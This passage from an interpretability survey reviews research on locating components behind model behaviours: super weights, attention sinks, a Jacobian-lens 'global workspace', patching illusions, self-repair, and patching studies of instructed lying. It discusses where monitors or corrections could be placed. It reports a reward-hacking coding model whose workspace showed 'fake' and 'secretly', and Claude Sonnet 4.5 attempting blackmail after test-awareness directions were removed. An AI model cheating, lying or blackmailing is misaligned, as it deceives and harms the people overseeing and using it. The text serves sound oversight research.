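All the other columns kept working normally, so these eight are a path set only for that column. Following their inputs all the way back brings in 1% to 3% of the model's components. In twelve models that other people had trained, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the sets had 2 to 16 members, and the largest models had sets near the small end of that range. All these sizes are upper bounds, because the search may miss a smaller set.

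The test also makes the task easier than in the intact model, because zeroing nearly everything removes the support for rival words, and the runner-up usually has 63% to 84% as much net support as the winner. Oskin therefore tried a milder replacement, a fixed linear map that predicts what each layer would normally add given its input. In a separate comparison, the median set had 18 members with this replacement and 16 with zeros, so small sets don't depend on zeroing the rest of the column.

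When Oskin ran the search from two starting points, about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no components in common. It is doubtful that this rules out a single point of failure among the components at that position, as it would in an ordinary fault tree, because so many contributions work against the predicted token that restoring a component may hurt the prediction.

### From one prediction to a behaviour

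Each of these counts is for one token in one context. Lying or refusing involves many predictions in many contexts, and the components that matter for one prediction may not matter for the next. Oskin took sets of components that were enough for one prediction and kept the same components at a position in a different text. Only 7% still produced the original token, and 89% produced neither that token nor the right one for the new text.

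Even when promoting the same word, a model relies on partly different components in different contexts. Oskin compared pairs of texts that ended in the same four tokens but led to different predictions. In the main model, about 8 of the 16 components that most strongly promoted a word in one text were also among the top 16 in the other.

To block a behaviour, a researcher needs one cut set that works for every prediction in which the behaviour can appear. Combining the small cut sets for each prediction could produce a very large set. A better candidate would be a component that matters throughout a task, such as the single neuron that carries a true-or-false verdict in some models.

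### Parts that nearly everything depends on

A few parts matter for almost every prediction. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight, one of the billions of numbers a model learns in training, could ruin a language model. They called such weights super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested five models by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and accuracy on school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%.

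| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13 → 47,951 | 61% → 27% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 10 → 42,024 | 73% → 61% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9 → 3,543 | 82% → 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8 → infinite | 80% → 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7 → infinite | 81% → 25% |

Mistral-7B loses nearly all its ability when one particular weight out of about seven billion is removed, which makes that weight a single point of failure in the strictest sense. In the other four models, the experiment removed several weights together, so it doesn't show that removing each one alone would be enough.

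Subramanian and colleagues also removed two weights from each of five other models and found no effect. They chose the largest weights, so the result shows that a large weight isn't necessarily important. It is thin evidence for their conclusion that not all models have this weakness, because Yu and colleagues had looked instead for weights that cause a sudden spike in the model's activations.

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention from later tokens despite carrying little meaning. The sink is usually the first token of the text. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described the spikes, which they called massive activations. These are a few values in the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and they mostly occur at attention sinks.

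*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the spikes appear abruptly within one layer. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early steps add the spikes, the residual stream carries them, and a few late steps cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, they last from the second layer to the second-to-last.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the cause down to one number in the input to one MLP layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, this input has 2,048 entries. At the first token, entry 894 was about 8.8 and every other entry was below 2 in absolute value. When the researchers fed the layer random numbers with the largest placed in entry 894, the layer produced a spike. It did not when they placed the largest in either of two other entries.

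This works because the MLP layers in such models multiply two transformed copies of their input together. If entry 894 is large, both copies grow in proportion to it, so their product grows with its square. Nearly all of this growth comes from neuron 1417, one of 8,192 in the layer, which writes to the few values in the residual stream where the spikes appear. The spikes therefore depend on one input entry and one neuron.

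### Why such parts tell a monitor little

Removing a super weight stops the model from writing sensible text. The weight is a single point of failure for lying only because it is one for everything else the model does, so blocking it to stop lies would also stop all the useful answers.

It would also be a poor place for a detector, which needs a value that differs between an honest answer and a lie. The spikes appear across very different inputs. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time. Mao and colleagues got a spike at the first token even from strings of random tokens. Sun and colleagues describe the resulting vectors as nearly constant, and so acting like extra fixed parameters of the model.

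Swapping such a value between prompts should change very little, because the value is nearly the same in both. Someone looking for places to monitor should therefore trust swaps more than zero ablation, which makes these sites look important.

A trained model can depend heavily on a part that a differently designed model wouldn't need. Sun and colleagues found that changes to a model's design can suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making it worse at predicting text.

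Retraining these weights doesn't work well either. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the weights they had ranked as super weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, accuracy on the science questions fell to about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers of OLMo-1B raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, although they ran that comparison only once.

### A shared workspace for reasoning

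A more useful site would carry information that changes with the task and that many computations share. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports something like this in Anthropic's Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain's specialised processes share information through a common channel of limited capacity.

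They looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change at position $t$ affects the top of the grid at the same position and all later ones ($t'$), and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

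Multiplying this by the model's final matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. An activation's J-space component is the part of it that a small number of these directions can express. The directions had readable content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers.

The capacity is small by several measures. About 25 of the directions were active at once in a typical cell, and they explained less than 10% of the variation in the activations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were detectable at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were related, such as animals, nearly all 80 were detectable once the model had read the first few, including those it had not yet read. The limit therefore seems to be on the number of separate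 topics more than the number of words.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found a similar limit of about five words in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs through the same layers several times. To change the contents there, the researchers had to intervene in every remaining pass.

### Which computations have to use the workspace

The workspace can have a small capacity without being a bottleneck. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it is one with questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

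For 90 such questions, they also used a different method to find a direction for the intermediate concept, then split it into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest, which carried 85% to 90% of the variation, did so in 28%. When they repeated the second swap but held the concept's J-space values fixed, the rate fell to 6%. Most of the second swap's effect therefore passed through the J-space, which is good evidence of a bottleneck for these questions. The bottleneck is not complete, because even the best swap failed about 40% of the time. Either the lens captures the workspace imperfectly or the model has other routes.

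Other tasks bypass the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

Removing the ten most active directions at every position, across the widest band of layers tested, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. It had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a text. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because it could then store intermediate results in the text.

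The study shows a shared channel of limited capacity, but only some computations must use it. Although the channel uses few directions at a time, it is not a small site, because it runs through every column and more than half of the layers, and most of the swaps had to cover all positions.

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results but is not convinced by all of the finer claims about it. He and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced several results, including those on translation between languages, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. In two-step recall, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and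 Paris whose directions are closely related. The experiment therefore does not clearly show a separate intermediate step in that model.

The workspace is more promising for detection than super weights are, because its contents change with what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly", which were almost absent in a comparison model. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive but never tried to in 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail 13 times. Nanda cautions that the removal may also have stopped the model from writing that the situation was a test, which alone could have changed its later behaviour.

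Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the workspace is enough. A harmful behaviour that a model has practised often might become automatic and bypass the workspace, the way continuing a Spanish text does. The lens can also miss ideas that can't be named with a single token.

### When patching a direction misleads

The workspace experiments change one or two directions and leave the rest of the cell alone. This is more precise than swapping a whole cell, but it can change the output through a pathway that the model wasn't using on either prompt, an error that whole-cell swaps avoid. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this in 2023 as an interpretability illusion.

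The smallest example has a site with two values, $(d, m)$, which are $(1, 0)$ on prompt A and $(-1, 0)$ on prompt B. Later layers ignore $d$. The output equals $m$, which is dormant because it is zero on both prompts.

Now suppose a researcher patches the diagonal direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from prompt B into prompt A. The patch changes the amount of $u$ in A's vector to the amount in B's and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ alone. The amount is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for A and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for B, so the patch subtracts $\sqrt{2}$ times $u$:

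$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,u = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

The second value is now −1, and so is the output. The difference between the prompts came entirely from a value that has no effect on the output, but the patch carried that difference into the dormant value. As a result, the direction appears to control the model's behaviour.

Patching the whole site reveals the mistake, because it turns $(1, 0)$ into $(-1, 0)$ and the output stays at 0. A researcher should suspect the illusion when patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole vector that contains it. Another check is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers and patch along what remains. Here that leaves $(0, 1)$, and patching along it does nothing because both prompts have the same value in that direction.

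The illusion is most likely when a program searches for the direction that changes the output most, because a mixture like $u$ scores well in that search. The Jacobian lens is less prone to the illusion because it calculates its directions from average effects over many prompts instead of fitting them to each swap, but the illusion is still possible.

An illusory direction can mislead someone choosing where to put a detector or a correction. A detector on $u$ would separate prompts A and B perfectly, but only by reading $d$, which has no influence on what the model does. A correction along $u$ could change the output by activating the dormant pathway, but it would leave the pathway that normally produces the behaviour untouched.

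## Removing components together: backups, self-repair and hidden cut sets

When a researcher removes a component, others may compensate. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. Self-repair hides cut sets from anyone who removes one component at a time, as with heads H1 and H2 in the four-site example. The best-documented case is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses on the Mary and John task, where the right answer is "Mary".

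### The indirect object circuit as a fault tree

Wang and colleagues grouped the attention heads in this circuit by function. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject", here John) move that information to the last token and make later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its logit. Eight backup name movers in the last three layers can do the same, but contribute much less while the main three are working. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the name that the others promote.

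In a fault tree for this circuit, the top event is that the model no longer favours "Mary". It occurs if the information about the repeated name doesn't reach the last token ($U$), or if the main name movers ($M$) and the backups ($B$) both fail:

$$F = U \lor (M \land B)$$

According to this tree, removing either group of name movers should preserve the behaviour, and removing both should stop it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports the measurements needed to check this. The researchers removed heads by setting their outputs to zero and recorded the logit difference between the two names, which they call the margin.

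| Heads removed | Individual effects added up | Effect of removing them together | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.57 |
| 3 main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.29 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The backups contribute 0.30 while the main heads are working and 1.02 once those heads are removed.

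If the behaviour requires a margin above 2, the tree is right that the two groups form a cut set together but not separately. If it requires only a margin above zero, the eleven heads are not a cut set, because without them the average margin is still 1.27 and the model favours the right name in 71% of sentences. Blocking the behaviour at this stage would then require removing more than the eleven heads that researchers have labelled as name movers.

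The heads' direct contributions to the margin show where some of the remaining support comes from.

| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution without the main name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The eight backups gain about 1.1, but the other 133 heads together gain slightly more, so the backups account for only about half of the heads' compensation. The other heads' net effect on the right name changes from negative to positive. Part of their gain probably comes from the negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the main heads are removed.

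The circuit is easier to break at its earlier stages. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowers the margin by 1.31, and removing the induction heads lowers it by 1.34. Each group is smaller than the set of eleven name movers, but removing it does as much damage. In another test, the researchers removed the three main name movers and the eight other heads that scored highest on a refined form of attribution patching in the intact model. Accuracy fell to 18%, although none of those eight heads was a documented backup. The researchers counted this as a failure because they were trying to identify the backups, but it was the best result in the comparison for stopping the behaviour.

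### Early measurements of self-repair

Self-repair also occurs in larger models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers recalculate. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because the ablation also deprives later layers of information.

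To find out why, they ablated one attention layer at a time and measured how the direct effects of the later layers changed. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found that some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the predicted token, lowered it less after an ablation.

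In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the loss predicted the compensation best for ablations at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation there came from the MLP layers, rather than from one attention layer taking over another's function.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

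*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied the removal of single heads on ordinary text, where earlier work had removed whole layers on factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's direct contribution, so removing the head raised the right token's logit.

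They identified two mechanisms, neither of which needs a spare part. One is the rescaling step, called LayerNorm in many models, that brings the last vector to a standard size before the model calculates the logits. Removing a head usually makes that vector smaller, so the rescaling magnifies everything that is left. If $S$ is the scale of the vector before the ablation, $S'$ the scale after it and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect, then with no other response:

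$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio of the scales is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31, instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat that figure as rough.

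In the other mechanism, later neurons partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons often do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible differ from text to text. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

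The backup name movers fit a third explanation. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads move names on other text even with nothing removed. When they gave the backups the input that the main heads normally read, the backups moved names as well. They suggest that several heads can do the job, that the earliest one usually does it, and that its output then signals to the later ones that the job is done. They also observed, informally, that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups. This agrees with the large effect of removing the induction heads in GPT-2 small.

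### Removing the main parts first

Since testing every group of heads takes too much compute, *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a narrower search for a researcher who already knows the main heads:

1. The program removes each remaining head by itself from the intact model and measures how much the next-token logits change.
2. It removes the main heads together.
3. It removes each remaining head again, this time from the damaged model, and measures the change in the same way.
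4. It ranks the heads by how much their effect has grown.

The score for a head $u$, with $\mathcal{E}$ for the size of its effect, is:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ with the main heads removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ in the intact model})$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero, because it doesn't alter the probabilities. With 141 candidate heads, the search takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the intact run.

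A toy model shows why the second round of removals can be necessary. Let $q$ be 1 if the main heads work and 0 if they don't, let $b$ be the same for a backup, and let the output be:

$$\text{output} = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

While $q$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the backup does. Removing the backup changes nothing and its gradient is zero, as with a component that isn't in the formula, so no score based on these measurements in the intact model can distinguish the two. Once $q$ is 0, the output equals $b$, and removing the backup destroys the output.

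The researchers tested the ranking against the eight documented backups using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Their score had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best importance score from the intact model alone and 0.758 for the size of each head's effect in the damaged model alone. The result also depends on which heads are removed. Sixteen other groups of three heads, chosen because removing them disturbed the model about as much, gave an average AUC of only 0.40.

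Even with an AUC of 0.941, the ranking has many errors near the top. The first eight heads included four of the eight backups, and the first twenty included about six. Real backups are also easier to detect without removing anything than the one in the toy model. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the main heads gave an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by attention from the last token to the correct name gave 0.96, though a researcher would need to know what the backups do to think of checking this.

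To test whether the heads they found do any repair, the researchers removed the main name movers and froze the chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond to the loss. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72. Removing the backups instead lowers it by 1.02, to 1.27. So a little over half of the backups' contribution when the main heads are gone comes from their response to the loss, and the rest comes from what they were already doing in the intact model.

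Freezing the top eight heads in the new ranking caused a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But a large loss doesn't prove that the frozen heads are the backups, because freezing eight heads chosen for their shared activity with the main ones caused a loss of 1.97, although only three were documented backups.

No other model has a documented list of backups, so the researchers used a different test on eight further models, with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models repeating sequences of random tokens, which induction heads help to continue, and removed the four strongest induction heads, then ten more heads chosen by each method. Heads chosen by the new score did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as random ones across the eight models, but simpler methods often did about as well. Heads ranked by their individual effects in the intact model did more damage than those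 chosen by the new score in three of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and the refined attribution patching scored slightly higher than the new score on average. The evidence that the new score is better at finding hidden backups therefore comes almost entirely from GPT-2 small.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair was already happening before the ablation. They gave four chat models pairs of factual statements, one true and one false but otherwise identical, and asked for a verdict of true or false on each. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, strongly influenced the verdict. They then replaced the core's activation on each statement with its value on the other statement in the pair, and added up the margins for the right verdict on both.

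| Model | Core neurons | Combined margin, intact | After the swap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core accounts for more than half of the verdict. But a swap also adds support for the wrong answer. If the margin responds linearly, neutralising the core would lower it by half as much as the swap does, or about a quarter of its original size. Even after the full swap, the average verdict was still right in every model, so these neurons are not a cut set at ordinary values. The verdict in Gemma reversed only when the researchers pushed the core twice as far as the swap does, to an unnatural value.

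Their main idea is to treat every ablation as a dose on one scale. If the core's activation is $a$ on the statement shown and $a'$ on its partner, a dose $\lambda$ sets it to:

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a')$$

A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it its value on the other statement. Suppose a neuron is at 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −1/3 for the true statement, which pushes the neuron past the midpoint towards "false". For the false statement, it is a dose of +1/3, which leaves a third of the signal in place. Ablating by zeroing therefore gives prompts different doses that the researcher didn't choose.

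Next, they measured how the contribution of later components changes with the dose. To get a component's contribution, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, with the core under the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. Between −1 and 1, the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its slope $\gamma$ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if the slope is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on. One neuron in Qwen has the fitted line −1.79 − 1.16λ, so it contributes −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 when the core is neutral and −0.63 after a full swap. The increase of 1.16 when the core is neutralised looks like a repair, but the neuron works against the right verdict in all three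 cases because its contribution stays negative.

The researchers examined 81 neurons and other directions that the core can influence. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for other components, because they picked directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

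The straight line is a good approximation. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model, though a parabola or joining the neighbouring measurements gave smaller errors. The response levels off beyond a full swap. The slope also tends to be steeper where the weights connect a component more directly to the core, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the weights predict the component's contribution in the intact model about as well, so these correlations only moderately support a separate coupling.

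A component that compensates for an ablation does not necessarily belong in a cut set. After the full swap in Qwen, overriding the neuron just described raised the margin on true statements from 1.12 to 1.50, so overriding it would work against someone trying to stop the verdict. In Gemma, the most prominent counterweight had by then switched to supporting the right verdict. Overriding it lowered the margin from 1.55 to 1.08, so it does belong in the cut set. To find out which case applies, a researcher can disable the core, remove the component again, as in the second round of conditional co-ablation, and check the direction of the change as well as its size.

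### Standby parts or standing couplings

*Conditional Co-Ablation* attributes compensation to dormant backups that become active when the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues instead hold that the later components respond to the core all the time, and that an ablation only makes this visible.

Their accounts overlap more than the wording suggests. In the toy model with output $q + (1-q)b$, removing the backup lowers the output by $1 - q$. As $q$ falls from 1 to 0, this loss rises in a straight line from zero. A perfectly dormant backup therefore also follows the dose law, and its line reaches zero exactly when the main heads are intact. A straight line counts against a switch that stays off until the damage passes a threshold, but it doesn't rule out backups.

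The best evidence against a switch in GPT-2 small comes from the study that calls the backups dormant. Weakening the main name movers in four equal steps raised the average damage from removing a backup from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104, in almost equal increments. The damage was small but not zero in the intact model, so the backups were already contributing there. These averages could still hide switches, because backups that turn on at different levels of weakening in different sentences would produce a smooth average curve. Plotting damage against the amount of weakening for individual sentences would settle this.

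Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2 small, using two of the three main name movers as the core and swapping the names instead of zeroing the heads. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. One of the negative name movers had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next head's. Most of the compensation in this test therefore came from a head that suppresses names, which had less to suppress.

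The studies got different results for head 6 in layer 10, one of the documented backups. When the first group set the main name movers to zero, this head's direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21. When the second group swapped names, it barely responded. The measurements aren't identical, but the difference makes sense if this head responds to whether any earlier head has moved a name, as Rushing and Nanda's explanation suggests. The main heads still write a name after a swap, although it is the wrong one, whereas they write no name after zeroing. Applying both interventions to the same heads and measuring the outcome the same way would test this.

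Another test would be to strengthen the main heads beyond their normal output. A backup that is always coupled to them should then contribute less than usual, whereas one that is already fully off can't contribute any less. Ahmad and colleagues only reduced the main heads' output from its normal level, so their results don't cover this case.

The answer affects whether someone correcting a model can rely on weak tests. If the compensation comes from a standing coupling, a few weak corrections show how much the rest of the model will offset a full one, at least within the normal range of activations. But if it works like a switch, a correction could succeed in mild tests and then fail at full strength because it triggered a backup.

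### A search that found no compact backup

Not every behaviour has backup components that can take over when others are removed. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between words for people and words for things in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" for one like "storm". They tested GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used a gradient-based program to rank the connections between components, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. This took 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models.

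A much smaller set was enough to stop the behaviour. When the researchers gave only the 20 highest-ranked connections their values from the other prompt, at most 6% of the difference remained in any model. The most damaging of the other groups of 20 they tried from the top 200 left 58%. The 20 highest-ranked connections are therefore a cut set for this contrast, though the test doesn't show that all 20 are needed.

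They then looked for a backup by permanently removing connections and running the search again on what was left. The best replacement recovered less than 0.05% of the difference after they removed the whole original circuit, and between 1.6% and 5.6% after they removed only the top 20 connections. This second search adds little to the first experiment, because with those 20 connections gone, the entire rest of the model preserved only 1.4% to 5.6% of the difference. A circuit made from the remaining parts could do much better only if some of those parts were pushing the output away from the right answer.

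Nothing compensates, perhaps because the cut connections come early in the model. One of the most important runs from the input to the first MLP layer. The two prompts differ in a single verb, so all of the difference enters the model at that token, and cutting the first few connections from it keeps that difference from reaching later components. The main name movers, by contrast, come near the end of their circuit, where other heads can still read the information they need. The animacy result therefore doesn't show that the later stages lack redundancy.

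Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup could be too spread out for their program to find, or might appear only with other data or another measure of success. They also used only prompts that the models already completed correctly. On different sentences that called for names instead of common nouns, GPT-2 small chose the right kind of continuation 86% of the time, but the circuit alone did so only 5% of the time. Other connections must support the behaviour in those cases, so cutting the same 20 might not stop it on those sentences.

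## Patching studies of lying and refusal

Researchers have also patched models to study lying and refusal, which matter more to an overseer than grammar does. Most of the lying experiments use a simplified form of lying, in which the model is told in the prompt to lie and answers in only a word or two.

Instructing a model to lie makes patching easy to set up. The researcher asks the same question twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, then copies activations from one run into the other. Because lying is the behaviour under study, copying activations from the lying run into the honest run is denoising, and the reverse is noising.

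### An early result in a 70-billion-parameter model

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, ran both tests on LLaMA-2-70b-chat. They asked it whether simple statements were true or false, using only statements that a much smaller model had classified correctly and confidently, so that wrong answers would rarely come from ignorance. With the best prompts, the model got over 95% right when told to be honest and less than 5% when told to lie. Guessing would give 50%, so a score near zero means the model works out the right answer and then reverses it.

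The researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying runs, five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 stopped much of the lying, raising accuracy from 2% to 63%, but this is closer to the accuracy of guessing than to that of the honest model.

Those five layers contain 320 heads. To find the ones that mattered, Campbell and colleagues left out one head at a time, patched the other 319, and measured accuracy on 50 statements. Accuracy fell when they left out any one of 46 heads, which make up only 0.9% of the heads in the model. Patching just those 46 raised accuracy to 83%, which is higher than patching all 320. Some of the other heads must therefore lower accuracy when patched, so the system is noncoherent. The test could also have missed heads with small effects, because accuracy on 50 statements can only change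 in steps of two percentage points.

The researchers chose the 46 heads using scientific facts, and the effect carried over to some other topics better than others. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Topic | Honest instruction | Lying instruction, heads patched from honest runs | Honest instruction, heads patched from lying runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
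| Cities | 83.9% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 40.2% | 35.4% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

For inventions and chemical elements, the model still answered wrongly more than half the time after the patch. With a different lying instruction, the same patch worked better and fully restored the honest model's accuracy on some topics. For facts, companies and animals, patching changed most answers in both directions, so the 46 heads come fairly close to controlling whether the model lies on these topics. But 46 heads at 25 positions make 1,150 places to change, which is not a small site.

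### Lies that take shape at the template tokens

A chat model's input contains template tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. These tokens are the same in every conversation and have no content of their own. Like the full stops in some models, they could collect information for later tokens to use.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found evidence that lies depend on template tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. In one test, they told the model to lie and asked it for the capital of Australia in one word. In the upper layers, the logit lens showed the true answer, "Canberra", at the question mark, several false candidates, including "Sydney" and "Perth", at a template token, and "Melbourne" at the last token. But the lens shows similar early signs of an answer when the model tells the truth, so these readings alone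 don't prove that the lie depends on the template tokens.

The researchers therefore disabled parts of the model on 200 prompts and scored how well it still lied:

1. They set the outputs of MLP layers at the template tokens to zero, five layers at a time. In roughly the first 15 layers, this made the model return to the truth.
2. They stopped the template tokens from reading the subject of the question, such as "Australia". This disrupted lying most around layer 10.
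3. They stopped the template tokens from reading the words that ordered the lie. This mattered most around layers 11 and 12.
4. They set all attention outputs at the last token to zero, one layer at a time. This had its largest effect around layer 13.

Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the template tokens as a scratchpad to combine the subject with the instruction to lie, and that the result reaches the last token around layer 13. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, the numbers to be added reach the last token only two or three layers higher.

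The fourth step is the weakest part of this account because setting all attention at the last token to zero also removes any information that token gets directly from the question and the instruction. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, blocking only the connection from the template tokens to the last token also reduced lying, which is better evidence for the scratchpad.

The scoring is also a weakness, because a garbled reply counts as less of a lie than a convincing falsehood. Damage to the model could therefore look like honesty, although the researchers checked separately that the first intervention restored true answers. Copying only the template tokens' vectors between an honest run and a lying run would avoid this problem and show whether the lie has to pass through those tokens.

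### Why twelve heads is an upper bound

Huan and colleagues next set individual heads to zero in layers 13 and 15, and only a few of the 64 had much effect on their own. They then searched all 1,024 heads in the model for a group whose removal would stop the lying. There are about 2.6 × 10²⁷ possible groups of twelve, so they used a greedy search, which starts with the head whose removal reduces lying most and repeatedly adds the head that reduces it most in combination with those already chosen. Choosing twelve heads this way takes about 12,000 tests.

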